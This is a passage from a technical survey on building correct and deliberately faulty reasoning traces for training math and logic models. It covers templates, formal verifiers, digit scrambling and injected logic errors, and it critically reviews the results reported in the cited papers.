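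Audits have also found flawed reasoning in solutions with correct answers. In *ProcessBench*, such solutions were far more common on olympiad problems than on GSM8K. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten correct-answer solutions from each of two models and found flawed reasoning in four from Gemma-2-27B and two from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One problem asked how many four-course programmes a student can choose from six courses if the programme must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses, algebra and geometry. There are nine, of which three include both mathematics courses, three include only algebra and three include only geometry. Gemma's solution reached nine by counting the first group three times.

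### The pencil problem as a template

A template replaces the numbers and names in a problem with variables. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K problems to test whether models could solve the same problem with different values. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template also contains a step-by-step solution procedure, so a program can fill in the problem and its solution together.

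For the pencil problem, the text becomes "A school has *b* boxes of *p* pencils. *k* pencils are broken, and *n* children share the rest equally." The rest of the template could be:

- **Variables:** *b* is a whole number from 5 to 20, *p* is 6, 8, 10 or 12, *n* is from 3 to 12, and *k* is at least 1.
- **Constraints:** *k* is at most a quarter of *b* × *p*, and *n* divides *b* × *p* − *k* exactly.
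- **Solution:** total = *b* × *p*; rest = total − *k*; answer = rest / *n*.

Suppose the program draws 10 boxes of 12 pencils and 7 children. The total of 120 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the number of broken pencils, *k*, must leave the same remainder. The values 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29 satisfy both constraints. If the program picks 8, it prints "10 × 12 = 120", "120 − 8 = 112" and "112 / 7 = 16". Without the divisibility constraint, it might pick 10 and give each child about 15.7 pencils. If there were no limit on breakages, it might pick 113, which gives a whole number but leaves only one pencil per child.

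Every line is correct if the template is correct. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore check that the original values satisfy the constraints and reproduce the original answer. This check alone would miss some errors. In the original pencil problem, nine children each get nine pencils, so a faulty template that returned *n* as the answer would pass, but with the new values it would return 7 instead of 16. Mirzadeh and colleagues also review ten random problems per template by hand, which should catch this kind of mistake, and re-examine any question that fewer than two models answer correctly.

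Templates make it easy to generate many solutions, but an error in a template can recur in all of them. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, for which GPT-4 wrote 7,473 templates that a program turned into about 7.47 million problems. One bad template would thus produce about 1,000 bad solutions. Templates also limit variety. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) explains that each GSM-Symbolic problem is one of a fixed set of templates with new quantities and names, so problems from the same template have their steps in the same order.

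### Generating the structure as well as the numbers

iGSM, the synthetic dataset behind *Physics of Language Models* (2024), varies the structure of the solution too. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give a worked example. The program first builds a hierarchy of habitats, animals and organs. It then draws a dependency graph, which records the quantities needed to compute each other quantity. After choosing a question, it computes only the quantities the question needs, each after those on which it depends.

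In the example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh, 21. The program adds glands and ilea to get the organs per manatee, then multiplies by the number of manatees to get the organs per marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which replaces each result with its remainder after division by 23, so the solution contains the line "21 + 18 = 16". Chi and Wang assemble their logic chains from a pool of rule templates in a similar way.

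iGSM guarantees that every solution is correct, and its paper counts more than 90 trillion solution templates. But the prose is strange, and the solutions contain statements such as "21 + 18 = 16", which are false in ordinary arithmetic. Such traces seem better suited to experiments on small models trained from scratch than to teaching a general model.

A program can also use the dependency graph to audit a model's solutions. Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models only on valid traces of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

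| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

None of these invalid traces failed because of an arithmetic error. At 23 operations, nearly half were malformed or used quantities in the wrong order, which a simple filter could catch. The program found the faults in the other 384 only by comparing them with the problem. Almost all had a step that used the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, a model could add the number of manatees instead of the number of glands and still get the right total, because both numbers are 21. If a filter removed every trace with a visible fault, 19% of the remaining correct answers would still have invalid traces.

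The 31.6% rate may not hold for larger models on ordinary problems. Arithmetic modulo 23 has only 23 possible answers, and always answering zero would score about 15%, so lucky matches with the correct answer are unusually common. On the other hand, the program misses some errors because it does not check whether a step adds or multiplies its inputs. The rise in the rate with problem difficulty is more informative than the exact rates, and it fits the human audits.

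### Turning symbols into prose

Template solutions sound mechanical. A language model can rewrite them in natural prose, but the guarantee of correctness then no longer covers the text used for training. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) creates problems in symbolic form, then uses a language model to turn them into word problems. Most of the symbolic problems use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Those written in SMT-LIB, a language for stating logical constraints, often led to word problems that sounded unnatural.

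When a model rewrites a trace, changes of meaning are harder to notice than altered numbers. For example, the model might turn "15 pencils are broken" into "all but 15 pencils are broken". The numbers are unchanged, but "96 − 15 = 81" no longer gives the number of usable pencils. A program that extracts the equations from the new text and recomputes them can catch altered digits, but it misses this error. Copying the calculation lines unchanged and rewriting only the words around them reduces the risk of such errors but doesn't eliminate it.

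### Provers and code execution

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reverse the order by having a model write the solution in a formal language and a verifier check each step. Their method, FoVer, uses the solver Z3 for logic problems and the proof assistant Isabelle for word problems. Z3 checks a logical step by looking for an assignment of true and false that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If none exists, the step is valid. For instance, "B" follows from "A implies B" and "A" because the premises cannot both be true while B is false.

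Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To get a label for every step, Kamoi and colleagues run it once per step and mark all the other steps with the keyword "sorry", which tells Isabelle to accept a claim without proof. A step such as "72 / 9 = 8" in the carried-error trace can therefore pass even though it depends on a false one. This does no harm when selecting chosen traces, as long as every step must pass, because the whole chain holds if each step follows from the premises and the steps before it.

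The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues use it to train process reward models, but the fully correct solutions could also serve as chosen traces for DPO.

The translation from word problem to formal statement is the weak point, because Qwen 2.5 7B writes the statement and Isabelle checks only that its format is valid. In one published example, the problem is to find a man's age in 2010. The formal statement sets that age to his current age plus "2010 − 2022 + 2005", which adds 1,993 years. The step that applies this rule is labelled correct in the data. It does follow from the formal premises, but those premises do not describe a sensible problem.

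The formal labels are still useful for judging prose. Kamoi and colleagues used *ProcessBench* to measure how well a model's scores separated correct from incorrect steps, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training on the formal labels raised the result from 67.4 to 77.3 for a Llama model and from 75.9 to 85.8 for a Qwen model. Training could also make a model too strict. The untrained Llama model scored a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44 at 1.00, but the trained one scored it at 0.68.

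### Symbolic checks in chain repair

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, use such checks to build DPO pairs directly. They train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to fill gaps in solutions, using data from MATH and Lean-Workbook, a collection of competition problems stated in the language of the Lean 4 proof assistant. They hide a few steps of a worked solution and show the model the verified steps on either side. The model writes four candidates for the missing part. A candidate can serve as the chosen response if the completed chain passes the verifier, and the rejected responses are sampled negatives taken from the candidates that fail.

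Cheng and colleagues sort about 312,000 rejected outputs into four classes.

| Class of rejected output | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary deduction is missing | 41% | 128,000 |
| Right structure, but a wrong constant, operator or proof-command argument | 27% | 84,000 |
| The output does not compile or run | 18% | 56,000 |
| A symbol appears that nothing defines | 14% | 44,000 |

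The second class, called near-misses, contains the clearest hard negatives. An output that does not compile probably teaches the model more about format than about reasoning.

The check is stronger for Lean-Workbook than for MATH. On Lean-Workbook, Lean 4 verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement. On MATH, according to the appendix, the verifier is a Python "eval" call on each step, which takes about 2 milliseconds. This call would pass the pencil trace with the skipped step, and the paper does not explain how it could detect missing deductions, the largest class of rejected outputs. The paper's description of the verifier as "a provably correct oracle" therefore fits Lean-Workbook much better than MATH. MATH supplied 450,000 of the 780,000 examples used for fine-tuning before DPO.

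Even so, the source of the labels appears to matter. On the hardest MATH problems, the system scored 53.7% when the verifier judged the pairs, 46.2% when GPT-4o judged them, and 49.8% without DPO. Poor labels thus seem to have been worse than no preference training. The paper's numbers need some caution, because the text reports a 2.6-point gain from DPO under the tightest token limit, but the table gives 39.7% both with and without it.

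### Correct text that is unlike the model's own

A correct solution may teach a model little if the model would never write anything like it. Chandra and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions, model-written solutions with right answers, and model-written solutions with wrong answers. For the main comparison, Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong solution where they could. They then trained smaller models on each set. The table gives the best test accuracy during training. In Countdown, which has no human-written solutions, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

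| Training solutions | Gemma-2-2B, MATH | Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% | 29% | 39% | – |
| Model-written, right answer | 23% | 38% | 58% | 36% |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19% | 40% | 59% | 16% |

These models learned more from model-written solutions with wrong answers than from correct human-written ones. Chandra and colleagues give two reasons. First, many of the wrong solutions were mostly sound. Of the ten they read from Gemma-2-27B, six had only minor problems. Second, the text was closer to what the smaller models would write. On MATH, the initial training loss of Gemma-2-2B was 0.86 on human solutions but about 0.58 on model-written ones, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

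The result is limited because the GSM8K sets had only 594 solutions each, and choosing the best test score during training overstates every method's accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of the MATH test problems, did better with human solutions (56%) than with Gemma's solutions that reached the right answer (52%).

Correctness also mattered when the style was held constant. On Countdown, right-answer solutions were far better than wrong-answer ones. In another experiment, Chandra and colleagues replaced varying shares of the right-answer MATH solutions with deliberately absurd ones, such as a lemonade recipe that multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons. Accuracy was 23% with no absurd solutions, 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, and 8% when they made up all of it.

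All these scores measure final answers, which are weak evidence of whether a model learned valid steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on iGSM traces whose opening sentences, about a fifth of the text, were shuffled. On problems with 20 operations, this model scored 83.9%, although none of the traces it generated was valid. The model trained on clean traces scored 83.3%.

One way to address the style problem is to reword correct solutions while keeping their content. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human MATH solutions without adding details. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, which did better with the paraphrases than with any other set. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the base model, so similarity of style may not explain the whole gain. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning, as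 can turning symbols into prose.

Chandra and colleagues did not test DPO, where style raises a further problem. If only the chosen trace is a paraphrase, the model can learn to prefer its wording. It is therefore safer to paraphrase the correct solution, check it again, and then inject the error, so that both traces have the same style.

### Merging several solutions into one

Another way to get chosen traces in a familiar style is to build them from the model's own output. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, start from the idea that all correct solutions to a problem pass through the same few essential points, which they call decision pivots. Their method has three stages:

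1. The model writes several solutions, and those with the right answer go into a pool. If there are none, it tries again with the answer revealed.
2. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on the training problems, merges the pool into one short solution. The original model must still reach the right answer when given this solution.
3. DPO uses the merged solution as the chosen trace and the other solutions in the pool as rejected ones.

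The procedure does not prove that the merged steps are valid, although Cho and colleagues call the merging model a verifier. If every solution in the pool makes the same mistake, the merged solution can contain it too. The rejected traces also have right answers, and some may be entirely sound.

With DPO, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 42.0% to 50.4% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, from 63.6% to 69.2% on MATH problems, and from 15.9% to 28.6% on medical exam questions. Random guessing among four or five options would score higher than 15.9%, so part of the medical gain may come from answering in the right format. When the original model did the merging, scores rose less, to 48.9%, 68.1% and 25.0%.

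The evidence for pivots is weaker than the evidence for the training gains. People marked the pivots in 500 questions, and for 87% of them at least one of ten solutions from the smallest model mentioned the pivot. Supporting the theory would require showing that nearly every correct solution mentions the pivot and that wrong solutions miss it more often. DPO on these pairs may instead teach a model to leave out unnecessary steps more than to avoid false ones. The chosen traces are condensed versions of the rejected ones, and models trained on them wrote about 750 tokens per answer, compared with 1,184 after training on the model's unfiltered solutions.

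## Errors injected by rule: corrupted digits and recomputed logic chains

A program can break a correct trace by following a fixed rule, without a language model writing the mistake. The rule can be as crude as scrambling the digits in one line, the main method in Lahlou and colleagues' *PORT*. Chi and Wang corrupt one inference in a chain of formal logic, then use a prover to derive what would follow from the mistake.

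### Scrambling the digits of one step

Lahlou and colleagues released their work in 2024 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025. They use the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, whose human-written solutions average 4.57 steps. They split each solution into one SFT example per step, which gives 34,197 examples. The prompt is the question with all earlier steps, and the response is the next step.

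A program turns an example into a preference pair by replacing every digit in the correct step with a random digit from 0 to 9 and leaving all other characters unchanged. The preference data excludes steps without digits. In the published example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The May calculation, "48/2 = 24", becomes "32/4 = 19", and the total, "48+24 = 72", becomes "25+98 = 12".

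The pencil solution would give three pairs. In one, the prompt ends with "12 × 8 = 96", the chosen step is "96 − 15 = 81" and the rejected step might be "27 − 64 = 30". The rejected side ends at that step, so the loss compares single steps, as in Step-DPO.

The program checks only that the new digits differ from the old ones. In arithmetic, this is nearly always enough to make the step wrong. There are a million ways to fill the six digits of "96 − 15 = 81", and only 5,050 of them give a true subtraction. Almost all of these true subtractions use numbers the problem does not supply, so they are still wrong in context.

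### What the training achieved

The main experiments use Falcon2-11B, an open model with 11 billion parameters. Training made three passes over the SFT data, then one over the preference data. Besides GSM8K, the tests were AQuA (algebra questions with five answer options), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and LastLetterConcat (joining the last letters of several words). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

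| Falcon2-11B | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC | LastLetterConcat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 | 16.67 |
| After SFT | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 | 17.34 |
| After SFT and DPO | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 | 18.67 |

After DPO, the model answered about 46 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems correctly than the SFT model did. On AQuA it answered 11 more of the 254 problems correctly, which could be chance. On ARC the final model did no better than the base model.

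The DPO model had extra training on correct solutions, but this probably does not explain its gain. There is no control with a fourth pass of SFT, but Lahlou and colleagues had tried one to five passes on a smaller Falcon model and found three to be best. A more serious problem is that they chose the DPO settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which inflates the 58.91%.

Other experiments make the effect more believable. With the same settings but training problems from AQuA, DPO on scrambled digits raised accuracy from 31.50% after SFT to 37.40% on AQuA, and from 54.89% to 57.70% on GSM8K. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, every method of making rejected steps led to higher GSM8K accuracy than the base model's 38.51%. The Mistral-7B comparison includes any effect of SFT, so it is stronger evidence for the full training procedure than for DPO alone.

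Lahlou and colleagues also tested three alternatives to DPO on the same pairs. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, reached 56.40% on GSM8K. KTO, which learns from individual responses labelled good or bad, reached 54.59%, below SFT alone. ORPO, which combines SFT and a preference term in one loss and has no reference model, reached 55.42%. Its best learning rate was the smallest tried, 1/800 of DPO's, so ORPO may hardly have changed the model.

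### A weaker model as the source of mistakes

Randomly corrupted digits are unlike the mistakes that people or models make, so Lahlou and colleagues also asked weaker models to write the next step, given the question and the correct steps so far. They used the replies as the rejected responses.

A weak model is often right. In the published example, a Llama model writes that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, "which is 24 clips". This is a sound first step, and using it as the rejected step would teach the model being trained to avoid it. A version of DPO designed for unreliable labels did not help, but scrambling the digits in the weak model's reply did. All the model-written steps used for the next table therefore have scrambled digits too.

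| Source of the rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step, digits scrambled | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| The same, three per correct step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |
| Gemma-2B | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Llama-7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| Falcon2-11B after DPO | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
| Llama-7B and scrambled correct steps | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |
| The same mixture, three times as many | 56.48 | 30.31 | 77.70 |

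On GSM8K, scrambling the correct step beat every scheme that involved a weaker model, and using Gemma's steps as the rejected ones was worse than no training. With three times as many scrambled steps, the model solved five more problems on GSM8K and five fewer on AQuA. The mixtures did best on ARC, where the largest gain over the base model was 1.6 points, or about 19 questions out of 1,172. Lahlou and colleagues suggest that more varied sources of rejected steps may help a model generalise to other tasks. This is possible, but the differences are small and the ranking of the schemes changes from test to test.

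The model-written steps may have done worse in mathematics because of their wording. A scrambled step has the same words as the correct one, so the model can lower the loss only by distinguishing the numbers. A step written by Gemma also has different phrasing, and the two responses often first differ at an ordinary word. The model can then lower the loss by preferring the style of the GSM8K solutions. No experiment distinguished between the two explanations.

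### What a model can learn from random digits

A competent model would almost never write "27 − 64 = 30", so it is surprising that a model learns anything from it. The position of the changed digits suggests that the model mainly learns to copy numbers correctly. If each digit is one token, then in nine pairs out of ten the two versions of "96 − 15 = 81" first differ at the 9 of 96, a number that the model only has to copy from the line above. Only about one pair in 10,000 keeps all four earlier digits and so compares two results after the same "96 − 15 =".

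DPO therefore most directly trains the model to copy quantities correctly from the question and earlier steps. It trains subtraction more weakly. The chosen step makes "81" more probable after "96 − 15 =", but the rejected step makes "30" less probable after "27 − 64 =", which will rarely appear in the model's context. Closing lines are an exception because the right and wrong numbers follow the same words, as in "The solution to the problem is 72", though here too the model only has to copy.

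The gain might also have little to do with recognising errors. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect makes already likely outputs more likely, so it would favour correct steps wherever the model was mostly right to begin with. Scrambling only the result of each calculation would help to decide between these explanations. If accuracy rose further, the comparison of results would matter, whereas if it fell, the model would seem to have learned mainly to copy.

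Lahlou and colleagues ran a side experiment that bears on the mathematics of matching endings. They kept the original later steps after the scrambled one, so a rejected trace for the pencil problem might read "27 − 64 = 30" and then "81 / 9 = 9". A mistake followed by matching text is the unfavourable case for DPO, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.30% to 57.01%, or about 17 problems. The drop fits the theory, but SFT on longer responses also lost 0.62 points. The unmodified method scores 58.30% here and 58.91% in the main results, so differences of about half a point seem to mean little.

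Adding three worked examples to every training prompt had a much larger effect. It reduced accuracy after DPO to 50.11%, below the base model, but slightly raised accuracy after SFT, to 55.95%. The drop is odd because the test prompts also contained worked examples. It suggests that the gains depend on unexplained details of the set-up.

### Breaking a chain that a prover has checked

Chi and Wang want to know exactly where a chain goes wrong, why, and what should follow. Their facts are statements that are either true or false, and their rules combine the facts with "and", "or", "if ... then" and "exactly one of". The program builds and breaks a chain in five stages:

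1. It picks a conclusion and works backwards through rule templates, choosing the intermediate facts that would support it. A prover confirms each step.
2. It chooses a step *k* and an error that fits the rule used there. A rule of the form "exactly one of A and B", for instance, allows the error of treating both as true.
3. For most error types, it asks the prover whether the false conclusion follows from the original prefix. If it does, the program drops the sample.
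4. It treats the false conclusion as a fact and recomputes the later steps.
5. A language model turns both chains into prose, using the same character, background story and sentence for each fact.

The third stage is needed because a faulty inference can produce a supported conclusion. Suppose the rule is "If A, then B or C", and A and B are both true. Someone who confuses "or" with "and" would conclude that C is true. If other facts in the prefix already imply C, the conclusion follows from the prefix despite the faulty inference, and the first-error label would be wrong.

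The same procedure would produce the carried-error trace of the pencil problem. The sample "96 − 15 = 72" passes the check because it does not follow from the prefix, and the program then recomputes the last line. A program that scrambled all six digits would produce that equation about once in a million attempts.

### Eleven types of error

Chi and Wang sort their errors into two groups. Truth-state errors break the rule used at that step, contradict a known fact or change a fact in a way that the rule does not allow. Structural errors use a rule in the wrong direction or rely on support that the chain has not supplied, though the conclusion may still be compatible with the facts. Shares are calculated over the 20,000 training samples.

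| Group | Error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-state | "Exactly one" read as "both or neither" | Exactly one of A and B; A is false, so B is false | 18.1% |
| Truth-state | "Exactly one" read as "at least one" | Exactly one of A and B; A is true, so B is true | 18.0% |
| Truth-state | "Or" confused with "and" | If A, then B or C; A and B are true, so C changes from false to true | 18.0% |
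| Truth-state | Dropped condition | If A, then B and C; B is false but C is true, so A is true | 9.7% |
| Truth-state | Misused implication | If A, then B; B is false, so A is true | 7.3% |
| Truth-state | Partial evaluation | If A, then B and C; A and B are true, so C is false | 4.6% |
| Truth-state | Vacuous truth | If A, then B; A is false, so B changes from true to false | 2.9% |
| Structural | Converse | If A, then B; B is true, so A is true | 6.5% |
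| Structural | Redundant step | The chain derives A again after establishing it | 5.9% |
| Structural | Circular reference | A supports B, and B supports A | 4.7% |
| Structural | Missing prerequisite | The chain uses a rule before deriving a fact that it needs | 4.3% |

Each error type is defined by the mechanism that produces the error, but different mechanisms can produce the same text. For example, if exactly one of A and B is true and A is known to be true, both misreadings of "exactly one" can lead to the false conclusion "B is true". A reader could find the error but could not tell which misreading caused it.

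The redundant step may not belong on the list. Its conclusion follows from the prefix, so it is prefix-valid under Chi and Wang's own definition. If a solution to the pencil problem repeated "12 × 8 = 96", the second line would be unnecessary but still correct. These 1,185 samples therefore teach concision, although they are meant to teach validity.

### A faulty chain that reaches the right conclusion

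In one published example, the conclusion to prove is that a baker called Monkey Buns never took over the family bakery. The table shows the example's logic without its prose.

| Correct chain | Faulty chain |
|---|---|
| F12 is false, so F9 is true | The same |
| F11 is true, so F10 is false | The same |
| F9 is true and F10 is false, so F8 is false | The same |
| F7 is true and F8 is false, so F5 is true | Missing |
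| F5 is true and F6 is false, so F3 is true | F6 is false, so F3 is true (first error) |
| F3 is true, so F1 is true | The same |
| F1 is true and F2 is false, so F0 is false | The same |

F5 means that he makes pastries shaped like animals, F3 that baking brings him joy, and F0 that he took over the bakery. The rule behind the faulty line is that if exactly one of F3 and F5 is true, then F6 is true. Since F6 is false, F3 and F5 must be both true or both false. The correct chain has just established that F5 is true, so F3 is true as well. F5 has not yet appeared in the faulty chain, so its steps don't rule out F3 being false.

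The faulty chain still ends with F0 false, which is correct. Outcome labels would therefore mark both chains correct, and a method that only rejects traces with wrong final answers could not produce this pair.

It is less clear that the faulty line deserves its label, because F3 does follow from the prefix through the step that the chain left out. The non-derivability check would have discarded the sample, which is why Chi and Wang use other checks for structural errors. Here they check whether the chain has already derived the facts that the rule needs. The pencil solution that jumps from 96 straight to "81 / 9 = 9" is a similar borderline case. Training on such samples teaches a model to write out its intermediate steps, which may be desirable but is different from teaching it to avoid false statements.

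The same chain illustrates recomputation. Suppose the program corrupts the fourth line of the correct chain so that F5 is false. The next rule still requires F3 and F5 to match, so F3 becomes false as well. Under the rule after that, F1 is true if F3 or F4 is true. F4 is already false, so neither condition holds and nothing follows about F1. The program then has to end the chain there, pick a different error, or add an unsupported line, which would be a second mistake.

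Arithmetic chains rarely get stuck in this way, because a calculation returns a value for almost any input. In logic, the chain must be able to continue after an error, which probably limits which errors can be injected at each step. The error changes no later step in either of the two published faulty chains. The Monkey Buns chain returns to the correct conclusions, and the other chain goes wrong only in its last line.

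### Results with a step scorer

Chi and Wang train a process reward model instead of running DPO. The model takes the goal, the known facts, the previous steps and the current step as input, and outputs "true" or "false". They label the first faulty step and every step after it false. The last two lines of the Monkey Buns chains therefore have the same content in both versions but opposite labels, so the model can distinguish them only from the preceding context.

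To test the scorer, a base model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of logic and language questions. The scorer rated every step, each solution received the score of its lowest-rated step, and the highest-scoring solution became the answer. The table gives average accuracy.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model as scorer | 0.528 | 0.567 |
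| Best scorer trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Scorer trained on injected errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Majority vote, as printed | 0.574 | 0.540 |

The gains over the untrained scorers are clear, but those over the best alternatives are only 0.016 and 0.005. With Llama, increasing the training samples from 5,000 to 20,000 raised the score from 0.545 to 0.591.

The seven Llama results for majority vote average 0.609, not the printed 0.574, which puts majority vote above the trained scorer's 0.591. The same table reports an oracle score, which counts a problem as solved if any of the eight solutions is right. On the temporal questions, the oracle scores 0.604 and majority vote 0.720, which is impossible because majority vote can be right only when at least one solution is right. The oracle's entries average 0.808, not the printed 0.860.

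A misprint in the temporal column alone could explain all three discrepancies. Values of about 0.475 for majority vote and 0.969 for the oracle would make both printed averages correct, and the trained scorer would then beat majority vote. Until someone corrects the table, the Llama comparison is undecided. The Qwen numbers are consistent, and the trained scorer does better in them.

### From logic to mathematics, and finding the first error

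Chi and Wang also tested the Llama scorer on *ProcessBench*, where a model must identify the first faulty step in a mathematical solution or label the solution error-free. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer that does well on only one kind gets a low score. For example, a scorer that was right on 90% of sound solutions but found the error in only 2% of faulty ones would score about 4.

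The average F1 was 4.1 without training, 10.0 with 5,000 samples and 19.2 with 20,000. This is a real improvement for a scorer that saw no mathematics in this training, but the scores are still low. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues measured 31.5 for a 7-billion-parameter scorer whose labels came from estimated chances of success, and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini when they asked it to criticise each solution. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) provides a closer comparison, a Llama-3.1-8B scorer that reached 46.9 after training on about 350,000 samples with human step labels. Chi and Wang give only the combined score, so part of their gain could also come from the scorer becoming less one-sided.

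In a separate test, Chi and Wang gave general-purpose models 100 of their own chains, each with seven to ten steps. Accuracy at finding the first error was 0.825 for Gemini 3.1, 0.575 for GPT-5, 0.333 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.160 for GPT-4o and 0.103 for Kimi K2.5. Most of these values cannot be fractions of 100 chains, so some chains must be missing from the count. The spread is still wide enough to show that the chains were hard for most of these models.

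All five models did better at judging single steps than at finding the first error. Gemini 3.1 scored 0.941 on single steps and GPT-5 scored 0.866. Chi and Wang take the gap as evidence that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification, but some gap would appear anyway. To place a first error at step five, a model must judge five steps correctly in a row. If its mistakes are independent, a model that is right on 94.1% of steps will do this in about 74% of chains, and one that is right on 86.6% will do it in about 49%. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5 both did better than that, so their results do not require a separate ability.

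### How the logic pairs could serve DPO

Each sample already contains what DPO needs. The known facts, the rules and the goal would form the prompt, the correct chain would be the chosen response, and the faulty chain would be the rejected one.

The shared opening must be worded identically in the chosen and rejected chains, or it will not cancel out of the margin. A language model writes the prose in stage five and could phrase the same step differently in each chain. Translating the shared steps once and copying them into both chains prevents this.

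The scope of the loss should depend on the error. In the Monkey Buns pair, the two chains end with the same two lines, which again is the unfavourable case for DPO. Putting the first three steps into the prompt and comparing only the next one avoids this, and the model would then learn to derive F5 before using it. For a truth-state error with a recomputed ending, comparing the whole rejected chain gives the model more information about what a wrong solution looks like, but it also penalises later steps that follow correctly from the mistake.

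The redundant steps probably belong in a separate experiment. Although a scorer that penalises repetition does little harm, a model trained with DPO never to repeat a derivation might also stop checking its work.

The scorer's results are poor evidence of how well DPO on these pairs would work. The scorer only has to detect a false step it is shown, whereas DPO changes what a model writes, and a model can detect a mistake that it still makes. The scorer can also rate solutions in any style, but DPO would make the model's own text more like the training pairs, which are stories about bakers with numbered facts.

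### Tell-tale signs

A model trained on injected errors may learn to recognise signs of the injection instead of the error itself. When digits are scrambled at random, one two-digit number in ten begins with a zero, so about 27% of scrambled versions of "96 − 15 = 81" contain something like "07". Other versions contain results of an absurd size. A model can lower the loss by avoiding such text without getting any better at arithmetic.

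Recomputing the later steps can also reveal which solution was corrupted. If the program replaces 81 with a different two-digit number at random and then divides by 9, about nine in ten of the rejected solutions will give each child a fraction of a pencil, which the correct solution never does. Restricting the false value to multiples of 9, such as 72, removes this sign but also rules out most of the slips that a real solver could make.

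The wording of a step can also reveal its label. Chi and Wang tell the translating model whether a step is correct and what kind of error it contains. They forbid a list of revealing words in the faulty part of a chain, including "mistake", "invalid", "depends" and "repeats". If correct steps keep using words such as "depends", their absence can itself indicate an error. The instructions also ask the model to state briefly why a correct conclusion fits the facts, and a faulty step may lack that explanation. One could test for leaks by removing the facts and rules and training a classifier on the remaining wording. If it could pick out the faulty steps, the data would need more cleaning.

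Reading the finished prose is a weak safeguard, because a coherent continuation hides where the error occurred. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that an early mistake can look plausible where it occurs and become visible only through its consequences. A reviewer might therefore blame a later line and conclude that the program's label was wrong.

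### Which mistakes the rules leave out

Scrambling digits leaves the operation, the wording and the number of steps unchanged. It cannot produce the skipped-step trace, which divides 96 by 9 and forgets the broken pencils, and it cannot corrupt a step without digits. Logical templates can produce such errors. Forgetting the broken pencils resembles a dropped condition, and using 81 before deriving it is a missing prerequisite. But more than half of Chi and Wang's samples confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one of", because their templates give many opportunities for this error. Chi and Wang acknowledge that predefined templates may not cover the errors of open-ended reasoning. One response is to have a model write errors on request, as in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*.

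Rule-made data may work best as a supplement to ordinary mathematical solutions. Pisano and Navigli generated about a million steps from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving a ferry, and a planning program graded each move on a five-point scale from impossible to optimal. A scorer trained only on these steps did worse on most tests than scorers trained on ordinary mathematical solutions, whose language is more natural. Mixing the two raised one Qwen scorer from 30.4 to 44.0 on *ProcessBench*, but raised the Llama scorer with human labels only from 46.9 to 49.3.

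Training on injected errors may not teach a model to notice the errors that models actually make, even when the rules can reproduce them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, wrote rules to imitate the errors that small models made in long multiplication, such as a wrong carry or one altered digit. With 10,000 attempts per error, the rules reproduced at least 95% of the models' own errors exactly. They then used SFT, not DPO, to train models to notice and correct the injected errors. A small Gemma model noticed 83% of injected errors in multiplication, but only 20% of the errors that the same base model made after ordinary fine-tuning.

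## Errors written or provoked by a language model

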